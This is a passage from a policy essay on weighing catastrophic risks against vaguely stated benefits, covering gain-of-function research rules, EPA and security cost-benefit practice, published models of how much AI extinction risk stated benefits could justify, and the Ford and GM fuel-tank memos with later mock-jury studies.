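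Critics could name the assumptions they rejected in Gryphon's calculations. Gryphon had first compared modified pandemic viruses with the 1918 influenza virus, and treated that virus's risk as acceptable because the government lets laboratories work with it. Starr had similarly inferred acceptable risk from accident statistics. But the 1918 virus was one of the deadliest in history, so almost any modification looks like a small change by comparison. According to the minutes of a January 2016 meeting published by NSABB (2016), Tom Inglesby of the UPMC Center for Health Security objected to using the 1918 virus as the threshold of acceptable risk. Ron Fouchier, who did such research in the Netherlands, complained that the study ignored the extra precautions in laboratories like his.

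The argument about benefits was vaguer. Inglesby said that Gryphon had overstated them and had mainly reported the opinions of the research's supporters. David Relman of Stanford University asked whether Gryphon had interviewed scientists who avoid these experiments. Gryphon's staff replied that everyone they interviewed used both these experiments and the alternatives, and that scientists who used only the alternatives had shown little interest in being interviewed. Kanta Subbarao, an NIH virologist, made the opposite complaint, that the study understated the danger of not doing the research. Neither side could say how large the error was, because there was no estimate to correct.

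Casagrande told the meeting that the absolute risk estimates were the weakest part of the study and shouldn't be the basis for policy. He thought it would be better to decide what level of risk was acceptable. But it's hard to tell whether a risk is below that level without an absolute estimate of it.

The board adopted the working group's recommendations unanimously on 24 May 2016, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB finalizes GOF guidance; White House to weigh in*. The White House based its *P3CO Final Guidance Statement* of January 2017 on similar principles. It requires reviewers to find that a project's potential risks are justified when compared with its potential benefits, and that no feasible, safer method would work equally well. Neither the board's recommendations nor the guidance sets a maximum risk or a minimum benefit. NIH lifted the funding pause in December 2017, so benefits described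 in words were enough to restart funding, with closer review.

In July 2026 the government reversed that decision. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2017 guidance and bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. It states that in some clear cases the potential benefits do not outweigh the potential risks, but gives no figure for either. Institutions must still write a risk-benefit assessment for borderline projects, and a single review body will publish a yearly account of its recommendations. Some infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warned that the country would be less prepared for future outbreaks.

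The COVID-19 pandemic had changed how people saw the danger, partly because some suspected that it began with a laboratory accident. But the benefits were little clearer than in 2016. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, found broad agreement that the research carries risks but no agreement on whether it had directly led to vaccines or treatments. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed, four said it had helped and four disagreed. Two administrations could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of research without explaining which benefit they valued differently.

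### Should officials guess?

Gaps like Gryphon's are common in regulation. *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (Masur and Posner, 2016) surveys how agencies handle them. Sometimes regulators put no money value on a rule's benefits, and sometimes they value a few and mention that others exist. They occasionally do the same with costs. Masur and Posner argue that a regulator who does this is not really doing cost-benefit analysis.

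When only one side of a tradeoff has a number, the missing number is usually the benefit. In OMB's 2023 count, this was true of all but one of the major rules with a dollar figure for only one side. *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (Sinden, 2019) examined 45 Environmental Protection Agency analyses of major rules. In 80% of them, the agency put no dollar value on at least one category of benefit it described as important or potentially important.

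Masur and Posner want regulators to estimate benefits even when they are hard to quantify. If a privacy rule costs $100 million a year and has $60 million in measured benefits, an agency that adopts it because of "unquantified gains in privacy" must believe those gains are worth at least $40 million. If the agency wrote down its guess, say $50 million, a critic could ask where the figure came from and someone could do a survey to improve it. Masur and Posner warn that without such estimates, agencies may regulate too much in some cases and too little in others, with no way of telling which.

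The usual reply is that the agency would be inventing the $50 million. Sunstein, in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, describes cases in which officials can list the possible outcomes but can't assign them probabilities. He also notes that officials have biases and may get their information from interested parties. An agency that already wants the privacy rule can easily come up with a guess above $40 million. Farber (2022), in *Unquantified Benefits*, adds that more analysis takes staff, money and time, and that delay is harmful when a rule would do a lot of good.

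Both sides have a point, but the worry about false precision applies more to a single figure than to a range. An agency that estimated the benefit at "between $10 million and $200 million" would show how uncertain it was while still telling readers that the rule might not be worth its cost. Readers can't learn that from "unquantified gains in privacy."

### How good would the rule have to be?

American security agencies often calculate how effective a rule would have to be to justify its cost, which avoids guessing how effective it will be. If terrorism causes expected losses of L a year and a rule costs C a year, the rule breaks even when it reduces those losses by the fraction C ÷ L.

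After 2001, the US government planned to require a passport or similarly secure document from travellers entering by land from Canada and Mexico, including Americans who had previously needed only a driving licence. RAND used a commercial model of terrorism risk to calculate what share of expected losses the rule would have to prevent to justify its cost. Those losses came to between $2.7 billion and $5.2 billion a year, depending on how deaths and injuries were valued. The rule would have to prevent 7% to 13% of them, which implies a cost of roughly $350 million a year. If the true risk were half what the model estimated, the rule would have to prevent 14% to 26%.

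Readers can test those figures against past cases. All 19 of the September 11 hijackers had entered the country through airports, where this rule would have changed nothing. In 1999, customs officers caught a man bringing explosives by ferry from Canada to attack Los Angeles airport, but he had a real Canadian passport, obtained under a false name. A reader could reasonably doubt that better documents at the land border would prevent a tenth of all terrorism losses. But two cases aren't enough to show that the estimate is wrong, since the rule might also deter people who never tried to cross. An ordinary reader also couldn't inspect the commercial model or see intelligence about current plots.

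The rule took effect in 2009, although only its cost had been measured. Readers could see from the calculation how much the government was risking on the rule, but the government could do the calculation without explaining why it expected the benefit to outweigh the cost.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used the same approach in 2008, when it proposed security programmes for large private aircraft. It lacked the data to estimate the risk of an attack, so it calculated break-even figures for four attack scenarios. Reviewers at the Mercatus Center gave this treatment of uncertainty four points out of five. That score is fair for admitting uncertainty, but an agency can get it without saying that its rule is likely to break even.

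### Cleaner air without a price

For decades the EPA estimated the dollar value of the deaths and illnesses that its air pollution rules prevent. In January 2026 it said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone while it considered other methods, though it would still report how much pollution a rule removes. Arnold & Porter's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) traces the change to a final rule of 15 January on emissions from gas and combustion turbines.

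The EPA still put a dollar figure on industry's costs, about $22.6 million a year for the turbine rule, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments*. Readers therefore see pollution in tonnes and costs in dollars, and have to work out for themselves how a tonne of pollution affects people's lungs.

The EPA defended leaving out the money value with the argument that critics of Masur and Posner would expect, that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". A spokeswoman insisted that the omission "DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing" the effect on health, The Republic reported. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* replies that the EPA has attacked peer-reviewed methods it had relied on for decades.

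Uncertainty is a poor reason to drop the estimate if the conclusion would hold despite a large error. Under President Biden, the EPA calculated that a stricter standard for fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every $1 spent, according to Newsday. If the true figure were a tenth of that, the benefits would still be more than seven times the costs. The turbine rule is much smaller, but at the official value of a statistical life, it would only have to prevent two deaths a year to be worth $22.6 million.

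The missing value matters even more for the options the EPA rejected. GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reported that the rule weakened limits on turbines. A stricter version would have cost industry more, so an analysis that puts a price only on the costs makes the weaker version look better, no matter how many lives the stricter one would save.

Opponents may struggle to get the number back through the courts. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told NPR that the agency has to consider both costs and benefits but that no enforceable rule specifies how, in remarks published by Bracewell (2026), the law firm where he works. In a separate case over the Biden-era particle standard, the EPA told a court in November 2025 that the standard was unlawful.

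Benefits described only in words were outweighed by a number in the turbine rule, but not in the passport rule or when NIH resumed funding virus experiments. Leaving a benefit in words doesn't reliably help either side, because decision-makers can give it whatever weight supports their decision.

### Five reasons to release a model

An AI developer has the same freedom. Suppose a company's new model adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people. That is an expected 100 deaths a year, so to break even the model would have to save 100 lives or produce $1.42 billion in other benefits each year. The company publishes its risk estimate and gives five reasons for going ahead: the model will speed up medical research, customers want it, society will gain, a careful company has to stay ahead of careless ones, and waiting would cost lives. All five could be true, but none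 shows that the benefits exceed the risk.

"Speeding up medical research" has the same defect as Gryphon's account of vaccines. It could mean ten lives saved a year or 10,000, and it leaves out the chance of no benefit. Anthropic could instead say whether it expects the model to prevent at least 100 deaths a year that existing models would not. Its published statements of benefits are mostly less specific than that.

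The company can measure customer demand by its revenue, but revenue only counts what the company receives. Suppose it expects $3 billion a year in sales. If $2.2 billion comes from customers who would otherwise have paid for its older model or a competitor's, only $800 million is new spending. If serving the new demand uses $500 million worth of chips and electricity, $300 million is left. The release could then be worthwhile only if users gain at least another $1.1 billion beyond what they pay, and the company would have to argue for that separately.

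The claim that "society" will gain treats the people who benefit and the people at risk as one group. At the 2016 meeting, Stephen Eubank of Virginia Tech said that a pandemic would threaten the whole world, while the benefits of the virus research might not reach everyone. Alta Charo, a law professor, said that decision-makers should take extra care when they impose risks on people who have no say. If the invented company has 50 million users and the disaster strikes people around the world at random, more than 99% of the dead will never have used the model. An estimate of what non-users gain would make this imbalance visible. They might eventually benefit from a new medicine, but probably not from faster coding.

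Strategic benefits are harder to test, and they can be used to justify almost anything. The 2026 virus policy opens by calling life sciences research necessary for American leadership in biotechnology. For the AI company, the benefit of staying ahead is a reduction in risk, so it should be measured in the same units as the risk it is supposed to offset. Suppose the yearly chance of disaster from the whole industry is 3 in 10,000 if a careless company leads and 1 in 10,000 if this company does. Its leadership would then be worth 200 lives a year. If the release makes the company only ten percentage points more likely to lead, the strategic benefit is 20 lives a year, compared with the 100 that the model puts at risk. For the strategic benefit alone to offset that risk, the release would have to raise the company's chance of leading by 50 percentage points.

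Rivals can make the same calculation, and each may believe that it is the careful one. If two companies release models on these grounds, they can cancel out each other's lead and leave the public with both added risks. A company that relies on this reason therefore has to say how it expects its rivals to respond.

The last reason, the cost of waiting, deserves more attention than people who worry about risk usually give it. Subbarao criticised Gryphon's study for ignoring the cost of the funding pause. But the size of that cost depends on whether people lose the benefits or get them later. Suppose the model would provide $4 billion a year in benefits until something better replaces it in two years, and that three more months of testing would halve its danger. Waiting would lose $1 billion in benefits, but it would also cut the expected deaths over the model's life from 200 to about 88, which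 is worth about $1.6 billion, so the company should wait. If the benefits were $8 billion a year, waiting would lose $2 billion and the company should release the model now.

If the replacement would also arrive three months later, the whole $8 billion in the first example is only postponed, which costs about $60 million at an interest rate of 3% a year. But a patient who dies during those three months never gets the benefit, so medical benefits need a separate estimate.

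### The least a developer could say about benefits

A statement of benefits could be short and still expose these problems. A company should write it before seeing the final risk estimate, for the same reason that Koessler and colleagues want companies to set risk limits in advance. A company that assesses a model's benefits only after learning that the model is risky will probably overstate them. *A simple benefit assessment framework to support decisions on human pathogen research* (2024) observes that people have defended the benefits of pathogen research most vigorously where others claimed that it was dangerous.

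For each major release, the statement would need to contain:

- the two or three largest benefits in their own units, such as deaths prevented or hours saved, with a low and a high estimate and the chance that they happen at all
- how much of each benefit people could get from models that already exist
- the part that goes to people who neither use the model nor own shares in the company
- any strategic benefit, stated separately as a reduction in risk, with the expected response of rivals
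- what people would lose if the release came three months later, and what the company could do with the time to make it safer
- a date on which the company will compare these estimates with what happened.

A developer that can't estimate a benefit could give the break-even figure and explain why it expects the model to exceed it, which would go one step further than the passport rule did. John Kadvany, a decision scientist who spoke at the 2016 meeting, suggested that the near-term benefits of research to science might be easier to assess than its health benefits, which take years to appear and are hard to trace to one project. An AI developer could similarly forecast how many drug candidates its model will bring to clinical trials within two years, and leave readers to judge how many of them will become medicines.

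Such a statement would cost little compared with training a frontier model, so Farber's worry about expense has less force here than it does for an overstretched agency. Companies could more reasonably object that competitors would learn from their forecasts, but broad ranges would protect most commercially sensitive information. If a company said that a model should save between 50 and 2,000 lives a year and puts 100 lives a year at risk, a rival would gain little, but readers would learn that the company isn't sure the release is worthwhile.

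## How much catastrophic risk would stated benefits of AI justify?

AI developers rarely estimate what the public gains from their models, but a few economists and philosophers have calculated how much risk AI's benefits could justify. They look at AI as a whole rather than at single releases, and at human extinction rather than smaller disasters. Their estimates of the justifiable extinction risk range from zero to 97%, and readers can trace the differences to their published assumptions.

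### Faster growth and a yearly risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate. Each year it runs, it also has a fixed chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to run it, and if people survive, they keep their higher consumption forever.

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. If the yearly chance of extinction is 1%, running the AI for another year costs people the equivalent of 6% of their consumption, which is less than the 10% they gain, so they should run it. At a yearly chance of 2%, the cost rises to 12%, and they should never switch the AI on.

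As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, so they would give up more dollars to stay alive. At a 1% yearly risk, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the cost of another year then equals the gain. How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called gamma (γ):

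- With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. People should run the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and exposes them to a 33% total risk of extinction.
- With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much wellbeing as the one before. People should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.
- With γ = 3, each doubling adds a quarter as much as the one before. People should stop after 2.4 years, when they are 27% richer and have taken a 2% risk.

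Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up", and the results are very sensitive to them. For any value of γ, the acceptable risk falls to zero once the yearly risk exceeds about 1.7%. If the yearly risk were 0.5%, people with logarithmic utility should run the AI for 140 years and accept a total risk of 50%. A safer AI can justify a larger total risk because people have reason to use it for longer.

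Jones points out that poor people should be more willing than rich people to accept risk from AI. Someone with logarithmic utility who lives on $4,000 a year instead of $40,000 would value a year of life at less than four times their consumption, so even a 2% yearly risk would be worth taking.

When γ is above 1, the wellbeing that consumption can provide has a limit. By Jones's figures, with γ = 2, an average American already has six-sevenths of that limit. He also considers a one-time risk that people take when they adopt the AI. With γ = 2, even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would justify only a 7% chance of extinction. With γ = 1, the same AI would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion that Jones finds unappealing.

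### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's model, people should accept a much larger one-time risk of extinction if AI also lengthens their lives. Suppose AI brings 10% growth and halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% with γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with γ = 3. Extra consumption does little for people who are already rich, but in the model an extra year of life keeps its value.

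Simple arithmetic explains most of this increase. Without AI, Jones counts each future year about 2% less than the year before: 1% because he discounts the future and 1% because some people will have died. The lower death rate reduces this to 1.5%, which makes the whole future worth a third more. A 75% chance of something worth a third more is as good as having the original for certain, so longer lives alone justify a 25% risk.

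Jones then gives the future more weight by lowering the discount rate. If AI makes everyone infinitely rich but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7% to 3%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too. But the 91% figure depends on the assumption that the death rate would stay at 1% forever without AI. If ordinary medicine could halve it within a century, people would lose only one century of longer lives by refusing AI, and the acceptable risk would be far lower.

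Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until AI is less dangerous. Houlden's extension of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) adds pauses. It also allows for economic growth without AI, which weakens the case for taking a large risk.

### Counting only people who are alive now

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also considers waiting, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and counts only the interests of people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that if the launch succeeds, new medicine will give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years.

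Suppose first that people must launch now or never, and that x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises their life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

If people can wait, safety researchers have time to reduce the danger, but some people die before they can benefit. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1 in 40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. Bostrom's equations imply that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

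(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

The table combines some of the waiting times he reports with the risk that this formula gives.

| Yearly reduction in risk from safety work | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% | Highest risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 97% |
| 1% | None | None | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
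| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The benefits are the same in every row, but the acceptable risk varies almost a hundredfold because waiting is more useful in some rows than in others. This illustrates Fischhoff's point that people accept options rather than risks. Someone who accepts a 19% risk of extinction may do so because they are pessimistic about safety research.

Bostrom also discounts the future, assumes that life after a successful launch would be better as well as longer, and lets additional years gradually lose value. In the choice between launching now and never launching, discounting at 3% a year lowers the limit from 97% to 44%. In the timing model, the three refinements largely offset each other. With all three, people should still launch at a risk of about 21% if safety work reduces the danger by 10% a year.

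He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, and then to slow down as they solve the easier problems. In many of his scenarios, people should therefore develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it. He also warns that a badly run pause could push AI development into secret or military programmes, or become permanent. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

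### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

One of Bostrom's simplifications overstates how many people would die during a short delay. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he gives everyone a 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year. But he also notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The actual rate is lower because most deaths occur in old age. If the death rate is 0.8% and safety work reduces the danger by 10% a year, the formula gives a launch threshold of about 6% risk instead of 19%. The correction becomes smaller for long delays, because the people now alive would grow older and die at a higher rate.

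He also attributes almost all future gains in life expectancy to superintelligence. In one scenario with a 50% starting risk, the best pause before deployment is 1.3 years. If other medicine had already reduced death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years at a lower discount rate.

Jones and Bostrom both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. By this reasoning, killing 97% of humanity and letting the other 3% live for 1,400 years would slightly raise average life expectancy. Almost everyone would reject that trade, and a 97% chance of extinction seems even worse because it would probably leave no survivors. Jones concedes that many people would treat the two cases differently and might therefore accept less risk of extinction.

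The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom measures how long and how well people live but mostly ignores what they want. In *Full speed ahead!*, he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for a chance to live to 1,000. People may also want humanity to continue after their own deaths. Bostrom considers concern for other people, but only for those already alive. He suggests that these concerns may roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want to avoid one to save their grandparents.

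Another critic, commenting on the forum version of the paper, argued that Bostrom's choice of moral framework determines his answer before he calculates anything, and that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble humanity's future on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think only the interests of living people matter, but that they may be one part of a more plausible view and are worth studying separately. He added that governments spend much more on current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. That is true, but it doesn't show that those governments would be indifferent to extinction.

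### People who don't exist yet

If future people count as much as living ones, extinction becomes far worse. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He then uses Bostrom's earlier estimate that 10 quadrillion people could live on Earth in the future. If they count too, the same risk amounts to 10 billion expected deaths.

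Bostrom's 2026 paper considers a superintelligence that would extend the lives of everyone now alive to 1,400 years. If it did nothing for later generations, and each of those 10 quadrillion people would live for 70 years, it would be worth an extinction risk of only about 1 in 64,000. If AI also lengthened future lives, the acceptable risk could be much higher, as it is in Jones's model.

Counting future people also changes how long it is worth waiting. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger from superintelligence with the danger that something else destroys humanity first. In this model, people should wait as long as another year of safety work removes more risk than a year of other dangers adds. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year and safety work reduces the risk from AI by 10% a year, people should launch when that risk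 reaches about 1%, compared with 19% in Bostrom's model. The threshold is lower because the only reason to hurry is the chance of losing humanity altogether, and individual deaths during the delay no longer count. Binder concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival would accept more.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that AI's supposed connection to human extinction doesn't justify treating it differently from housing, medicine or war. If tiny changes in the chance of extinction outweigh everything else, a government could justify almost any sacrifice by the people it serves. But this is a reason to give future generations limited weight rather than none.

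The acceptable risk also depends on whether the future people have to be human. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that many AI developers are utilitarians, or lean that way, and want to maximise the total wellbeing of all sentient beings. Some might risk human extinction to create a universe full of happy AIs. Jones and Bostrom both count extinction as a complete loss, but a utilitarian who expects AIs to have good lives might not. That person could accept a very high risk to humans, and readers who saw only the number might assume the expected benefit was a cure for cancer. Utilitarian reasoning can also support extreme caution, as the calculation with 10 quadrillion future people does.

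### Paying to reduce the risk

Governments don't have to settle how much future people matter before they spend money on safety. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base policy on the value of distant generations, because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. But they find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

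A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a disaster would kill all 340 million Americans, and a programme reduced the chance of it by a tenth of a percentage point. The programme would prevent 340,000 expected deaths, worth about $4.8 trillion at the official value of a statistical life. That value applies because the reduction in each person's risk is small. The calculation doesn't count people in other countries or future people.

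Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's economic output per person. If the danger is spread over 20 years, spending 5% of GDP a year could be worthwhile, depending on how much it reduces the risk. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

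The amount of safety spending depends heavily on the assumptions. In *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, Klement quotes Jones's figures of 5.9% of GDP a year if safety spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5% if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren.

These results are consistent with the high acceptable risks in Jones's earlier paper. Someone who would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for enormous wealth should still pay a great deal to reduce that chance. A developer that publishes only the highest risk it will accept doesn't reveal how much it would spend to reduce it.

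### Who agreed to the gamble?

Häggström asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their family when a bridge starts to open ahead of them. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Most passengers would refuse. Häggström argues that AI developers have an even stronger duty than the driver not to take such a risk, partly because the driver at least asks the passengers. Even a correct estimate of the benefits would not by itself entitle a company to take the risk on behalf of 8 billion people.

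He wants democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He doesn't think every person should have a veto, since this would prohibit any large project that affects many people. In his reply to Bostrom, he suggests that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. There is no obvious way to hold such a vote, but the demand has some merit because Jones's and Bostrom's results imply that people's interests conflict. Poor, old and sick people have more to gain from an early launch, and less to lose, than people who are young, healthy and comfortable.

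Some people simply state the risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this number a person's "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%, partly because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If every release had a 2% chance of causing extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

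### The same number from different assumptions

| Source | What AI provides | Main assumptions | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 10% yearly growth | γ = 1, 1% risk a year | 33% in total |
| Jones | 10% yearly growth | γ = 2, 1% risk a year | 4% in total |
| Jones | 10% yearly growth | γ = 1, 2 or 3, 2% risk a year | 0 |
| Jones | Infinite consumption | γ = 2, one-time risk | 7% |
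| Jones | 10% yearly growth and half the death rate | γ = 2, one-time risk | 29% |
| Jones | Infinite consumption and half the death rate | γ = 2, one-time risk, little discounting | 91% |
| Bostrom | 20 more years of life | Living people only, launch now or never | 33% |
| Bostrom | Life expectancy of 1,400 years | Living people only, launch now or never | 97% |
| Bostrom | Life expectancy of 1,400 years | Same, with a 3% discount rate | 44% |
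| Bostrom | Life expectancy of 1,400 years | Living people only, no discounting, safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year | 19% |
| Binder | Protection from other dangers | Humanity's survival counts | A few percent |
| Calculated from Häggström's population figure | 1,400-year lives for people now alive | 10 quadrillion future people count equally | 1 in 64,000 |
| Aaronson, cited by Häggström | Protection from other dangers, among other benefits | Personal judgement | 2% |

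Suppose an AI company announced that it would accept a total extinction risk of 4% from AI. It might expect a few years of rapid growth and think that additional wealth soon stops mattering, as Jones does when γ is 2. It might instead expect people to live for 1,400 years, and want to wait because safety research halves the danger every year. Or it might care mainly about humanity's survival and hope that AI will prevent other disasters. Critics would need different arguments in each case, and they couldn't tell from the 4% which one to use. This is a serious problem for Levy and Perl's claim that a published limit makes the tradeoff visible.

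Critics can check the details of an explicit model. For a starting risk of 95% and safety progress of 1% a year, Bostrom lists a wait of 14.3 years, but his own formula gives about 31. Houlden found an error in the code behind Bostrom's table of optimal pauses and published a corrected version, in which pausing is optimal in some cases. Readers can also dispute larger assumptions, such as the death rate Bostrom uses or Jones's assumption that medicine would never improve without AI.

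Even so, an author who wants a particular answer can find assumptions that produce it. With γ = 2, faster growth alone can't justify the 10% to 25% risk that Amodei has estimated, but growth combined with a halved death rate can. A company that published such a model would at least have to defend its medical forecast and explain why people couldn't get the same treatments more safely by waiting.

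People may also skip the published assumptions. "A 97% risk is acceptable" is much easier to repeat than the conditions behind it, and Häggström worries that policymakers will take Bostrom's paper as a guide. A company could reduce this danger by publishing several rows together, including at least one where its preferred decision is wrong.

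## What happens to those who state the tradeoff openly?

When a company publishes its reasoning about catastrophic risk, critics can check that reasoning and also quote it against the company. American carmakers learned this after they compared the cost of safer fuel tanks with the deaths those tanks would prevent. Their experience is some of the best evidence on whether requiring companies to state the tradeoff would lead them to give candid numbers or to avoid such numbers.

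### What Ford calculated

In the early 1970s, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, was considering a rule to limit fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. Ford opposed the rule and wrote an analysis of its costs and benefits for the agency. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduced the figures:

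| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |

This memo covered rollovers in cars and light trucks across the American industry, and it counted losses to society rather than Ford's legal bills. Many people remember it instead as a calculation about the Pinto, a cheap small car notorious for catching fire when another car hit it from behind. In that version, Ford's executives worked out that compensating the families of people who burned to death would cost less than an $11 repair. The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected the story in his 1991 article "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case".

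Mother Jones had estimated that at least 500 people burned to death in Pintos, but NHTSA's investigators knew of 27 deaths in rear-end fires. According to *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), which draws on Schwartz's figures, the car's overall death rate was 8.7% below the average for subcompacts in 1975 and 4.7% below it in 1976. Schwartz didn't clear the Pinto completely, since one comparison put its rate of fatal rear-end fires about 22% above that of similar cars. But the correction never became as well known as the original story. Nearly 20 years after Schwartz's article, a WardsAuto columnist invoked exploding Pintos in a piece about Toyota, and a Ford manager wrote in to object.

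The most famous lawsuit concerned a 1972 crash that killed a Pinto's driver and badly burned a 13-year-old passenger. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, and the courts later cut this to $3.5 million. The economist Viscusi (2015) writes in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* that the plaintiffs used the memo in court to portray Ford as callous. But by Schwartz's account, the judge refused to admit the memo as a basis for punitive damages, so the award is weak evidence that jurors punished Ford for doing the analysis.

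Ford's critics also had a reasonable complaint. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objects that Ford used the calculation to fight a safety standard. The result also depended on a very low value for a life, $200,000. Viscusi traces that figure to typical court awards, which mainly replace lost income, and NHTSA had published almost the same figure in 1972. If Ford had valued each death at more than about $690,000, the change would have been worth its cost. The $9.1 million that American transport officials used for 2012 is about $1.7 million in early-1970s prices.

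### General Motors and the $2.20 fire

In 1973, Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors, valued a death at $200,000 and calculated that preventing deaths from fuel fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car to the company. He added that it was "really impossible to put a value on human life".

His memo reached a Los Angeles courtroom in 1999. A speeding drunk driver had hit a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind, and the fire severely burned a woman, her four children and a family friend. The plaintiffs argued that GM could have moved the fuel tank to a safer place for $8.59 per car. The jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. One juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." A judge later reduced the punitive damages to about $1 billion.

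Viscusi calculates that preventing the fires would have been worth about $77 per car at $7 million per life, a typical value in economic research at the time of the trial. GM should therefore have moved the tank on ordinary cost-benefit grounds. The juror objected to using any numbers, but a better cost-benefit analysis would also have faulted the design.

Neither case can show whether the public punishes companies for weighing lives against money or for undervaluing the lives. Separating the two requires an experiment that keeps the company's decision the same and changes only its reasoning.

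### Viscusi's mock jurors

In an experiment published in 2000, Viscusi had 489 people eligible for jury service read about a carmaker that could have changed an electrical system for $400 per vehicle, or $40 million in total. The change would have prevented ten expected deaths, at $4 million per life saved. The company didn't make the change, people died, and a court awarded their families $800,000 in compensation. Participants then decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much.

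Different groups read different accounts of how the company had reached its decision. Viscusi (2002) reported a follow-up study of 206 people that tested two more accounts.

| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it thought any risk was insignificant | 85% | $1 million |
| An analysis that valued each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
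| An analysis that valued each life at NHTSA's $3 million | No fewer | $10 million |
| An engineer's analysis that it ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| An analysis, with an explanation of how similar ones had improved its cars | 76% | $1 million |

The company that followed the government's own method received the heaviest penalty. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated the company's $3 million figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to make the company care more about safety. In *Corporate risk analysis*, Viscusi argues that a sound analysis should protect a company from a finding of negligence as well as from punitive damages.

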